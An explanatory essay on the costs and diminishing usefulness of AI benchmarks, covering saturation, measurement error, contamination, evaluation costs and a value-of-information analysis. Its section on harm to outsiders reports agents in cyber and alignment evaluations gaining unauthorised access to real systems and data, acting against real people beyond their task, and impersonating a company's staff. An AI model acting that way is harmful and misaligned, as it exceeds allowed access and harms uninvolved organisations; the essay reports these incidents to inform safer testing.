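# Retiring or replacing AI evaluations that are costly or poorly predictive

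## What AI evaluations are for and how they lose their use

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. Companies publish the results when they release a model, researchers use them to follow progress, and governments have begun to build evaluations into policy. *BetterBench*, an assessment of 24 such tests by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, cites the UK AI Safety Institute's testing software and Article 51 of the EU AI Act as examples. But tests become less useful over time as models reach the top of the scale, errors turn up in the questions, answers leak into training data, and high scores stop predicting good results in use. Someone then has to decide whether to drop the test, fix it or pay for a new one.

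### Four kinds of evaluation

The most common kind of AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The score is usually the share of tasks or questions, called items, that a model gets right. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes an early case in which OpenAI, about five years ago, gave the same school mathematics test to a group of children aged nine to twelve, who scored 60%, and to an AI system, which scored 55%. Under the definition that Reuel and colleagues adopt, a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a community of researchers takes them up as its shared means of comparison.

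An agent evaluation tests a model on tasks that take many steps. It needs a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and retries. In OSWorld 2.0, for example, the agent has to complete jobs on a computer. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

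When a model is tested with a scaffold, its score depends on both. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the agent must discover by acting in them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a scaffold that lets the model carry its own notes forward. It scored 99.9% with a scaffold that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

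In an expert red-team exercise, specialists probe a system freely to find the most harmful thing they can make it do. They usually report a specific finding rather than a percentage. According to OpenAI, experts who examined Astra with its production safeguards off found that it could exploit previously unknown flaws to run arbitrary code in hardened web browsers.

An uplift study is an experiment that compares people working with AI help to people working without it. Researchers might give a group of novices the same laboratory task and let a randomly chosen half use a chatbot. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' completion rates. It depends on whether people can use the information the model provides, which benchmark scores don't measure. Uplift studies are slow because researchers have to recruit participants and wait for them to do the work.

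Controlled tests provide information that is missing when companies announce striking feats. Adamczewski and Bloom make this case for mathematics in *FrontierMath Erdős*, building on a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. Parts of a solution may already have been in the published literature, and rival models have seldom been tried on the same problems. A benchmark with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget removes all of these defects except the one about prior literature. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each. In a year full of announcements about AI mathematics, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four systems solved none.

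### Four uses of a result

People use evaluation results to rank models, track the field's progress, choose products, and decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, judged that none reached "High" in AI self-improvement, and set its safeguards accordingly.

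What an evaluation must do depends on its use. Ranking models requires a test that can detect small differences between them. Tracking progress requires using the same test for several years, so it must be hard enough that scores can keep rising. A buyer needs tasks that resemble the buyer's own work, and a safety team needs to know whether a model is above or below a threshold.

A test can therefore lose one use and keep another. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. In late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* showed the five best models scoring between 93.8% and 95.8%, too close together for a useful ranking. Lower-scoring models released in October and November ranged from 1.9%, for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, to 81.7%, for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. The test can still help someone choose among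 these models if such puzzles are relevant to the job.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, also no longer separates the top models well. OpenAI's comparison puts six models between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA's Diamond subset. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that runs several benchmarks, calls GPQA "clearly saturated" but argues that reasoning tests in general still have a role. When an agent fails at a long, realistic job, a narrower test can help show whether poor reasoning was the cause.

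### Reliability, validity and measurement error

Reliability is the degree to which a repeated test gives the same result. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath collection of original mathematics problems, once through the ChatGPT website and once on its own scaffold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems (13%) in each run, and eight different problems across the two. Although a single run was a fair guide to the score, it did not reliably show whether GPT-5 Pro could solve a particular problem.

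Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. On FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns an answer and gets one point if the answer is correct, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The reasoning is not scored, so a shortcut that gives the correct answer earns the same point as a sound argument. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved by an AI. He said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

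Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast an outcome outside the test, such as whether programmers accept the code a model writes for them. A score may not carry over even to a similar test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, against around 20% for the company's Fable-class models. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 and Fable 5 were statistically tied. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and Ning thinks the pattern fits training on puzzles of that genre. This is only a hint, because his test cannot show what Opus 5 was trained on and is one person's benchmark.

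Discriminative power is a test's ability to tell models apart by more than its own measurement error. Part of that error is easy to calculate. The items in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions that its designers might have written, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* independent items right, the standard error of its score is

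√( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

A model that scores 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, halving it takes four times as many items. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports margins that match the formula. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%, plus or minus 3 points, on 290 problems in the easier tiers, and 19%, plus or minus 6 points, on the 48 private problems in Tier 4.

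Now suppose that a second model scores 82% on the same 500 items, two points above the first. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.5 points. Analysts usually want a gap of about two standard errors, or five points here, before they take it seriously, so a two-point lead may be noise.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same items, because only the items on which they disagree affect the gap between their scores. If one model alone solves a share *a* of the *n* items and the other alone solves a share *b*, the standard error of the gap is √( (*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n* ). With *a* at 6% and *b* at 4%, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a two-point lead is still doubtful. The same lead looks real if *a* is 2.5% and *b* is 0.5%, because the standard error falls to 0.8 points. Readers therefore need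 the results on each item, as well as the two totals, to judge a lead. Many benchmark developers don't supply even a simpler measure of uncertainty. Reuel and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they assessed did not report statistical significance.

The formula leaves out errors from faulty answer keys and the choice of scaffold. It also gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, even though a model that solves 41 problems out of 41 could still, at the usual 95% confidence, fail about 7% of problems of the same kind.

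### How quickly scores have risen

The best score on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 was 3.0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition on the test that drew 1,455 teams that year, the best of which scored 24% on a private set of puzzles. Commercial models scored higher, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% in December 2025, according to ARC Prize. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% on July 9, 2026, fourteen months after the best score was 3.0%. GPT-6.2 set the newest high, 95.8%, on November 17, a gain of 3.3 points after four more months of model releases.

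Tier 4 of FrontierMath seemed likely to stay difficult for much longer. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its problems. Each spent several weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer. According to 量子位, Epoch AI once wrote that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which opened the same day, gives it as 6.25%, or three of 48 problems.

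By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that every earlier system had failed, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. LLM Reference, a site that collects scores, has since listed GPT-6.1 Sol at 100%, attributing the score to an Epoch AI run of September 29.

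The earliest and latest scores are not quite comparable because the problem set was corrected in between. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the correction probably accounts for some of the rise from 38% to 88%. But scores rose from about 5% to 38% on the original set in less than a year.

### Ways of failing and ways of responding

Both tests are now saturated, meaning that the top models score near the highest level the benchmark allows and can no longer be told apart. Researchers have proposed an index to measure saturation. A benchmark is stagnant when the top models cannot be told apart but score well below that level. A low ceiling on scores may indicate faulty items, which are questions with mistakes in the wording, the answer or the grading program. Epoch AI's June update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

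Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI worried about contamination in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it but 39.0% on a new version that OpenAI built using flaws from June to August 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memorisation could explain these drops, but so could harder flaws in the new version. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of its original 48 private Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back, which is evidence against leakage, but only modest evidence because there are so few problems.

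A task can also become outdated. Epoch AI's newsletter describes the old recipe for a reasoning benchmark as text-only questions with easily graded answers, which human experts can work out in several hours. Many people now use AI for long jobs that involve images, software tools and results that take judgement to grade. Scores may also stop tracking real outcomes, rising while the work that people get from the models does not improve. Some tests become too expensive to run often. The two ARC-AGI-3 runs of Astra cost $26,000 and $19,000, and the budget for one system on all 68 problems of FrontierMath Erdős is $20,400.

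Evaluators have five main responses. They can retire the test, which under Reuel and colleagues' scheme means telling users, archiving the data and code, and marking the benchmark as retired. They can repair it by correcting bad items or getting more information from the good ones. They can run only some of its tasks, or predict a model's score from other results without running the whole test. Or they can replace it with something harder and closer to real work. The right choice depends largely on the fault. Correcting the answer key doesn't help when every leading model already passes the test, and running fewer tasks makes a contaminated test cheaper but no more trustworthy.

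## Weighing the cost of an evaluation against what it tells

Retiring a test saves money and replacing one usually costs money, so anyone choosing between them needs to know what the test costs and how useful its results are. Testing takes computing and expert labour, and can delay a release. In 2026, testing also harmed organisations that had no part in it.

### Computing and API fees

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed public account of the costs of a project that runs agents on nine benchmarks with the same software. It reports spending about $40,000 on computing to test nine models. This covered 21,730 rollouts, each a single attempt by one agent at one task, so the average attempt cost a little under $2.

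The leaderboard has grown since then. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) counted 242 runs, each of which took one agent through all of a benchmark's tasks. The runs cost about $46,000 in total, or $190 each on average, in API fees, which model companies charge for the text their models read and write. These fees vary so much that the average is a poor guide to the cost of any one run, as Ndzomga's figures for seven of the benchmarks show.

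| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost per run | Highest cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Uses live websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | Fixes reported faults in software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web search | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 |
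| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the computations in research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| USACO | Solves competitive programming problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 50 | $22 | $180 |

At the median prices, testing one agent on all seven costs about $790. The most expensive GAIA run cost more than three times that. Much of the spread comes from model prices. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens (fragments of words) it read, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10.

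The scaffold also affects the cost of an evaluation, and spending more doesn't guarantee a better score. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two agents on Online Mind2Web. Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored 42% for $171. A buyer would probably care more about the difference in cost than about the two points, but a leaderboard that lists only accuracy doesn't show it.

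Newer models remain expensive to test. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 prices for three frontier models. A pass over all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, and a pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost up to $2,270. Developers pay these amounts repeatedly because they retest an agent after changing its prompt, scaffold or model. At GPT-5.5's price of $760 per pass, 24 passes over SWE-bench Verified would cost $18,240.

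Benchmarks that assign whole research projects cost more. In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face estimates that one evaluation costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for a language model to grade the work. OpenAI made a version for groups that couldn't afford this, which costs about $4,200 because nobody runs the agent's code. Without running the code, the cheaper version can't show whether the replication works.

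Most of these figures cover only one attempt at each task, which is too few if the user needs an agent that works every time. Hugging Face cites a TAU-bench case in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when success had to be consistent across eight runs. Running the original leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

### Labour and delay

The leaderboard's $40,000 cost doesn't include the researchers' time. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared software, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. Someone also has to check what the agents did. After paying for the runs, Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help search the logs and found that leaked data had invalidated the results from one TAU-bench scaffold.

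Collecting human results for comparison adds to the labour of an evaluation. RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, includes 71 attempts by human experts. Each attempt was limited to eight hours, so the total was at most 568 hours of skilled work.

New test material can cost more than either labour or computing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a model.

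The cost of delay is harder to estimate. A company that holds back a model for testing loses sales, and its customers wait longer for a useful product. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share one access point and soon reach its usage limit. These restrictions save the company time but weaken the testers' evidence. The company pays for the delay, but other people would bear much of the damage from a missed danger, so a company that considers only its own costs will tend to test too little.

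Testing during training could reduce the delay at the end. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues for moving away from last-minute tests because a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal evaluation, before the company decides whether to release it.

### Harm to outsiders

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that evaluations would often expose a model to the outside world and advised testers to establish safety protocols. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found six, affecting three organisations, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfigured test environment that was connected to the internet when it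 should not have been.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but evaluators run such tests many thousands of times, and a single run can do serious damage. In the worst of the three incidents, the models obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations when it published its account, and neither had noticed anything. Evaluations can therefore harm outsiders, and nobody will budget for that harm unless the evaluator looks for it.

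Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations, including the external ones, on July 23. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reports that internal and external tests had resumed under stricter rules. Testers now have to cut off internet access by default, check the environment before each evaluation and monitor the model's actions as it works. These precautions add labour to every evaluation.

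Other testers had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluation activity around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI was affected later that month. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events, involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which agents in an alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data.

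### What a result is worth

A test is worth running only if its result could change a decision. The value of information is how much the result lowers the expected loss from that decision. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If a company will release a model with the same safeguards whatever the test shows, the result is worth nothing for that decision, however accurate it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests for dangerous capabilities, and adds that a company may let other priorities override an accurate result.

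Suppose a company is about to release a model that it thinks has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost 100, in whatever unit the company uses. Safeguards would cost 5 and remove the danger completely.

Without a test, the company can release the model unprotected, with an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10, or add safeguards, with a certain loss of 5. It adds the safeguards because 5 is the smaller loss.

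Now suppose that a test is available with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and specificity is the share of safe models that it clears. The company will add safeguards if the test flags the model and release it unprotected if the test clears it. Its expected loss then has two parts:

- **Safeguards:** The test flags a dangerous model with probability 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and a safe one with probability 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The company therefore pays for safeguards 27% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.27 × 5 = 1.35.
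- **Misses:** The test clears a dangerous model with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, at an expected cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1.00.

The total is 2.35. The company would lose 5 without the test, so the test is worth 2.65 before subtracting the cost of running it. Even a perfect test would be worth only 4.5, because the company would still have to pay for safeguards on the 10% of models that are dangerous.

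The test is valuable because it can move the company's estimate of the chance of danger across the threshold at which safeguards are worth buying. Safeguards cost 5 and prevent a loss of 100, so that threshold is 5%. The company's estimate starts at 10%. A flag raises it to 33%, and a clear result lowers it to 1.4%, low enough to do without safeguards.

Suppose next that models improve until the test flags nearly all of them, including the safe ones. Sensitivity rises to 99%, but specificity falls to 5%. The test now flags a model with probability 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.954, so safeguards add 4.77 to the expected loss. Misses add 0.10 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.10. The total is 4.87, so the test is worth only 0.13.

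A flag from the worn-out test raises the chance of danger only from 10% to 10.4%. The test's little remaining value comes from the 4.6% of models that pass, which have a 2.2% chance of being dangerous. If sensitivity had stayed at 90% while specificity fell to 5%, a model that passed would still have an 18% chance of being dangerous. The company would then add safeguards after either result, so the test would have no value. The chance that a passing model is dangerous matters most for a rule-out test, which is used to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

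These values still have to exceed the cost of testing. If one unit is $1 million, the worn-out test is worth $130,000, more than almost any of the computing bills above. But a 2% chance that the test itself causes a 10-unit harm would add an expected loss of 0.20 units, or $200,000, which is more than the test is worth. The same risk would reduce the original test's value by less than a tenth. When the stakes are this high, labour, delay and possible harm may matter more than the API bill in a developer's decision about whether to keep an old safety test.

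### Published estimates

There is little formal work on this trade-off. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) claims to be the first to include dangerous-capability tests in a model of AI development. It treats such a test as providing an estimated lower bound on what frontier systems can do. It also argues that information about future dangerous capabilities is very valuable compared with the small investment in testing. To turn such an estimate into a value like the 2.65 above, an analyst would still have to specify the decision, the harm from a miss and the cost of safeguards.

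Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, come closer to a price by asking how much reliability each dollar buys on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They want to know whether a ranking of models would hold up with other tasks and other scaffolds. For one benchmark with *t* tasks and *a* scaffolds, they define the reliability of the ranking as

*M* / ( *M* + *S*/*a* + *T*/*t* + *E*/(*a* × *t*) )

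Here *M* is the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. *S* is the variation that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, *T* is the variation that arises because some models suit some tasks better, and *E* is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks the last two terms but does not change *S*/*a*. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

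The full set of nine benchmarks reportedly cost more than $47,000. An evenly balanced selection of tasks is projected to give similar reliability for about $19,000, so roughly $28,000 of the spending added very little reliability. This supports running fewer tasks on each benchmark. It doesn't show how much the ranking is worth, because even a perfectly reliable ranking is worth nothing to a buyer who would choose the same model without it.

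### Why the sums are only a guide

The probabilities in a real calculation are guesses, and the answer can depend heavily on them, so two people who agree about a test's accuracy can disagree about whether to run it. If the prior chance of danger is 2%, the test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity is worth 0.73. If the prior chance is 40%, the test is worth nothing, because a model that passes still has a 7.7% chance of being dangerous and the company would add safeguards whatever the result.

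Sensitivity is also hard to measure, since a tester would need models known to be dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* points out that training such models on purpose carries risks, even for safety research. Testers often can't observe the harmful outcome either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that ethics or cost can rule out an end-to-end test. Nobody can check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so testers use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions. They have to guess how well a score on the substitute tracks the danger.

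The example also assumes a single decision-maker, but real results have several users. A score that changes nothing for the developer may still change what a customer buys or what a regulator requires. A full account would add up the value to all of them and, if the developer published the detailed results, count the cost only once. Hugging Face describes how a company, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for overlapping runs because earlier evaluators published only a summary score. These costs also burden academic groups more than large developers. A $40,000 evaluation is less than 0.1% of the cost of a model that took $50 million to train, but a single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

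More information can do harm when several parties can act on it. A lone decision-maker can ignore a test's result, so a free and harmless test never has negative value for them. But *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that published results could show a developer that it is falling behind and lead it to cut back on safety to catch up. The results might then help the company that ran the test but harm everyone else.

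Finally, a calculation for one release leaves out the value of a long record. Even a test that barely informs today's decision lets evaluators compare the new model with earlier ones, and these results are one of the few sources for the prior probability in the next calculation. If evaluators stop running the test, they can fill the gap later only if the models released in the meantime are still available. An old test that is cheap and harmless may therefore be worth keeping for its record alone, but this argument is much weaker for a test that costs $20,000 a run or puts outsiders at risk.

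## The case for retiring benchmarks that no longer separate models

Developers publish benchmark scores in launch announcements, and many of the buyers and officials who read them there can't tell which benchmarks no longer separate models. That is the reason to retire such benchmarks, even though an old benchmark's record is a reason to keep running it. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that evaluators should stop using outdated or flawed benchmarks on current and future models.

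### What a worn-out test costs

The most obvious cost of keeping these benchmarks is wasted money. Even one pass over SWE-bench Verified costs hundreds of dollars, and when the leading models are tied, the scores don't help rank them. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores available by March 2026, most of them reported by developers. The top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. A buyer ranking those five would have learned much more from GPQA, which has since become saturated too.

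An old test can also keep people from adopting a better one. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that some benchmarks stay in use because they are linked to an influential model. Their example is ImageNet, the image-labelling test that made the neural network AlexNet famous.

Benchmarks that no longer separate models also make it easier to overstate results. A developer whose model leads by half a point can call it state of the art, even if the lead is noise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking, so the top rank more often depends on chance. Some of the shrinkage may come from the tests themselves, because scores approaching 100% have to converge even if the models' abilities don't.

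The most serious problem with a saturated benchmark is that it can hide how dangerous a newer model is. Once a model scores 97% on a test of chemical knowledge, its successor can gain at most three points, however much more it can do. In slides about a study of benchmark saturation, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) describe the worst case as a saturated test with known validity problems, because it "creates false confidence" that a question about a model's abilities is settled. San Joaquin and colleagues also point to the risk of safety-washing, in which a company presents weak evidence as proof that its model is safe. Retiring the test removes the false confidence but doesn't reveal the danger, so this argument is stronger when a better test is available.

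A benchmark on which the best model scores 80% and the fifth scores 60% still ranks them well. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that if the top model scores 80% at launch, "the benchmark is already dead". The paper recommends that designers aim for a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, but a low starting score doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful for long, as ARC-AGI-2 showed.

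### Why developers keep old tests

San Joaquin and colleagues argue that AI companies have little incentive to drop a benchmark on which their models look superior. Changing tests breaks the continuity of leaderboards, undermines earlier claims and complicates the company's public message. The benchmark's creators may also resist, to protect their past work, software and reputation. No regulator requires anyone to check whether a test is still valid, so the same benchmarks stay in use.

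San Joaquin and colleagues support this account with earlier critiques and examples such as Llama 4, which they say Meta tuned specifically for conversational benchmarks. They don't measure how long companies keep using tests that favour them, so the size of the effect is unknown. Companies can also have the opposite incentive, because a company that trails on a benchmark gains if everyone abandons it. Outsiders therefore have reason to check a developer's call to retire a benchmark as carefully as its praise for one.

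### How to calculate saturation

To retire benchmarks that no longer separate models, evaluators need a way to measure that separation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index that compares the spread of a benchmark's top scores with the noise in them. Anyone can calculate it from a public leaderboard.

1. Take the scores of the five best models. Call the highest *s*₁ and the fifth *s*₅, and write both as shares between 0 and 1.
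2. Replace the number of items, *n*, with a smaller "effective" number, *n*^0.5, which is the square root of *n*.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models: SE = √( ( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅) ) / *n*^0.5 ).
4. Divide the gap by its standard error: *R* = ( *s*₁ − *s*₅ ) / SE.
5. Calculate the index: exp(−*R*²). It equals 1 when the five models are exactly tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise.

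Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when the index is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below that. They chose five models because a smaller group would give unstable results and a larger one would include older models.

Suppose the best model scores 80.9% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth scores 78.0%, a gap of 2.9 percentage points. The index uses the square root of the number of items, about 22.4, as the sample size, so the standard error of the gap is √( (0.809 × 0.191 + 0.780 × 0.220) / 22.4 ), or 12.1 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives an *R* of 0.24. The index is then exp(−0.24²), or 0.94, which indicates very high saturation.

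With the same scores but all 500 items counted, the standard error falls to 2.6 points, *R* rises to 1.14 and the index drops to 0.28, which is low.

Akhtar and colleagues take the square root of each benchmark's item count because the benchmarks in their study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full counts, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would look unsaturated even when their top scores were close together.

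### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues selected 60 benchmarks to study. They began with 190 from 61 model reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others from widely cited papers. They kept text-only tests with clear scoring and enough leaderboard data, and dropped tests from the developers' reports that appeared in fewer than five of them. They then added some tests, such as multilingual ones, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each of the 60.

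Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, with the share rising from 42.9% of those released in the previous 24 months to 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. Benchmarks with more items tended to be less saturated. Age and size were also the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that controlled for the other properties.

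Several features that designers might expect to slow saturation made no detectable difference. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as tests with a fixed set of answers. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were younger, averaging 33 months compared with 49. Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Akhtar and colleagues controlled for age.

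Expert authorship was the most promising design choice. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and a few, including ARC-AGI, still separated the top models after years of use.

Akhtar and colleagues don't treat saturation as bad in itself. If a test is valid and covers its subject well, scores that converge near the top may mean that models have mastered the task, and evaluators can then retire the test. Saturation is a problem when scores converge because the test is too small or too shallow to show differences that still exist.

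### How far to trust these findings

The result on private test sets is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the chance of saturation from 48% to 24%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the private group would look no better than the public one. Akhtar and Reuel state in their slides that private test sets have "no protective effect", but the data show only that the study didn't detect one. Privacy is also useful because a high score on a test that has never leaked is better evidence of ability.

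The simple age trend is also weak, and it was not statistically significant. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group of benchmarks, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest. The regression explains about 88% of the variation, but it uses nine kinds of property to explain 60 benchmarks, and a model that flexible can fit chance patterns in the sample.

The effect of test size is partly built into the formula. In the worked example, raising the number of items from 500 to 50,000 while leaving both scores unchanged lowers the index from 0.94 to 0.56. A bigger test does measure more precisely, so the advice to write more items is sound. But the regression isn't independent evidence for that advice, because its outcome variable is calculated partly from the number of items.

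The choice to use the square root of the number of items matters more. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full number of items, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. Counting more items can only lower the index, so the other 49 must all have moved to less saturated categories. When they ignored the number of items, 23.3% of the benchmarks kept their category, and when they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did.

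The order of the benchmarks was much steadier, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.92 across these changes (1 means identical order). The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

Akhtar and colleagues examine five benchmarks in detail. The table gives their figures, and its last column shows *R* recalculated with every item counted.

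| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index | *R* | *R* with every item counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.51 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 0.78 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 1.23 | 8.7 |

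By the usual standard, which Akhtar and colleagues also state, two scores differ reliably when *R* is above 1.96. With the square root, none of the five benchmarks passes. Even Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, fails, although 11.4 points separate the first model from the fifth and Akhtar and colleagues say it retains "strong discriminative power". Counting every item gives a more believable result, in which LiveCodeBench, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam pass and MATH-500 and LiveBench fail.

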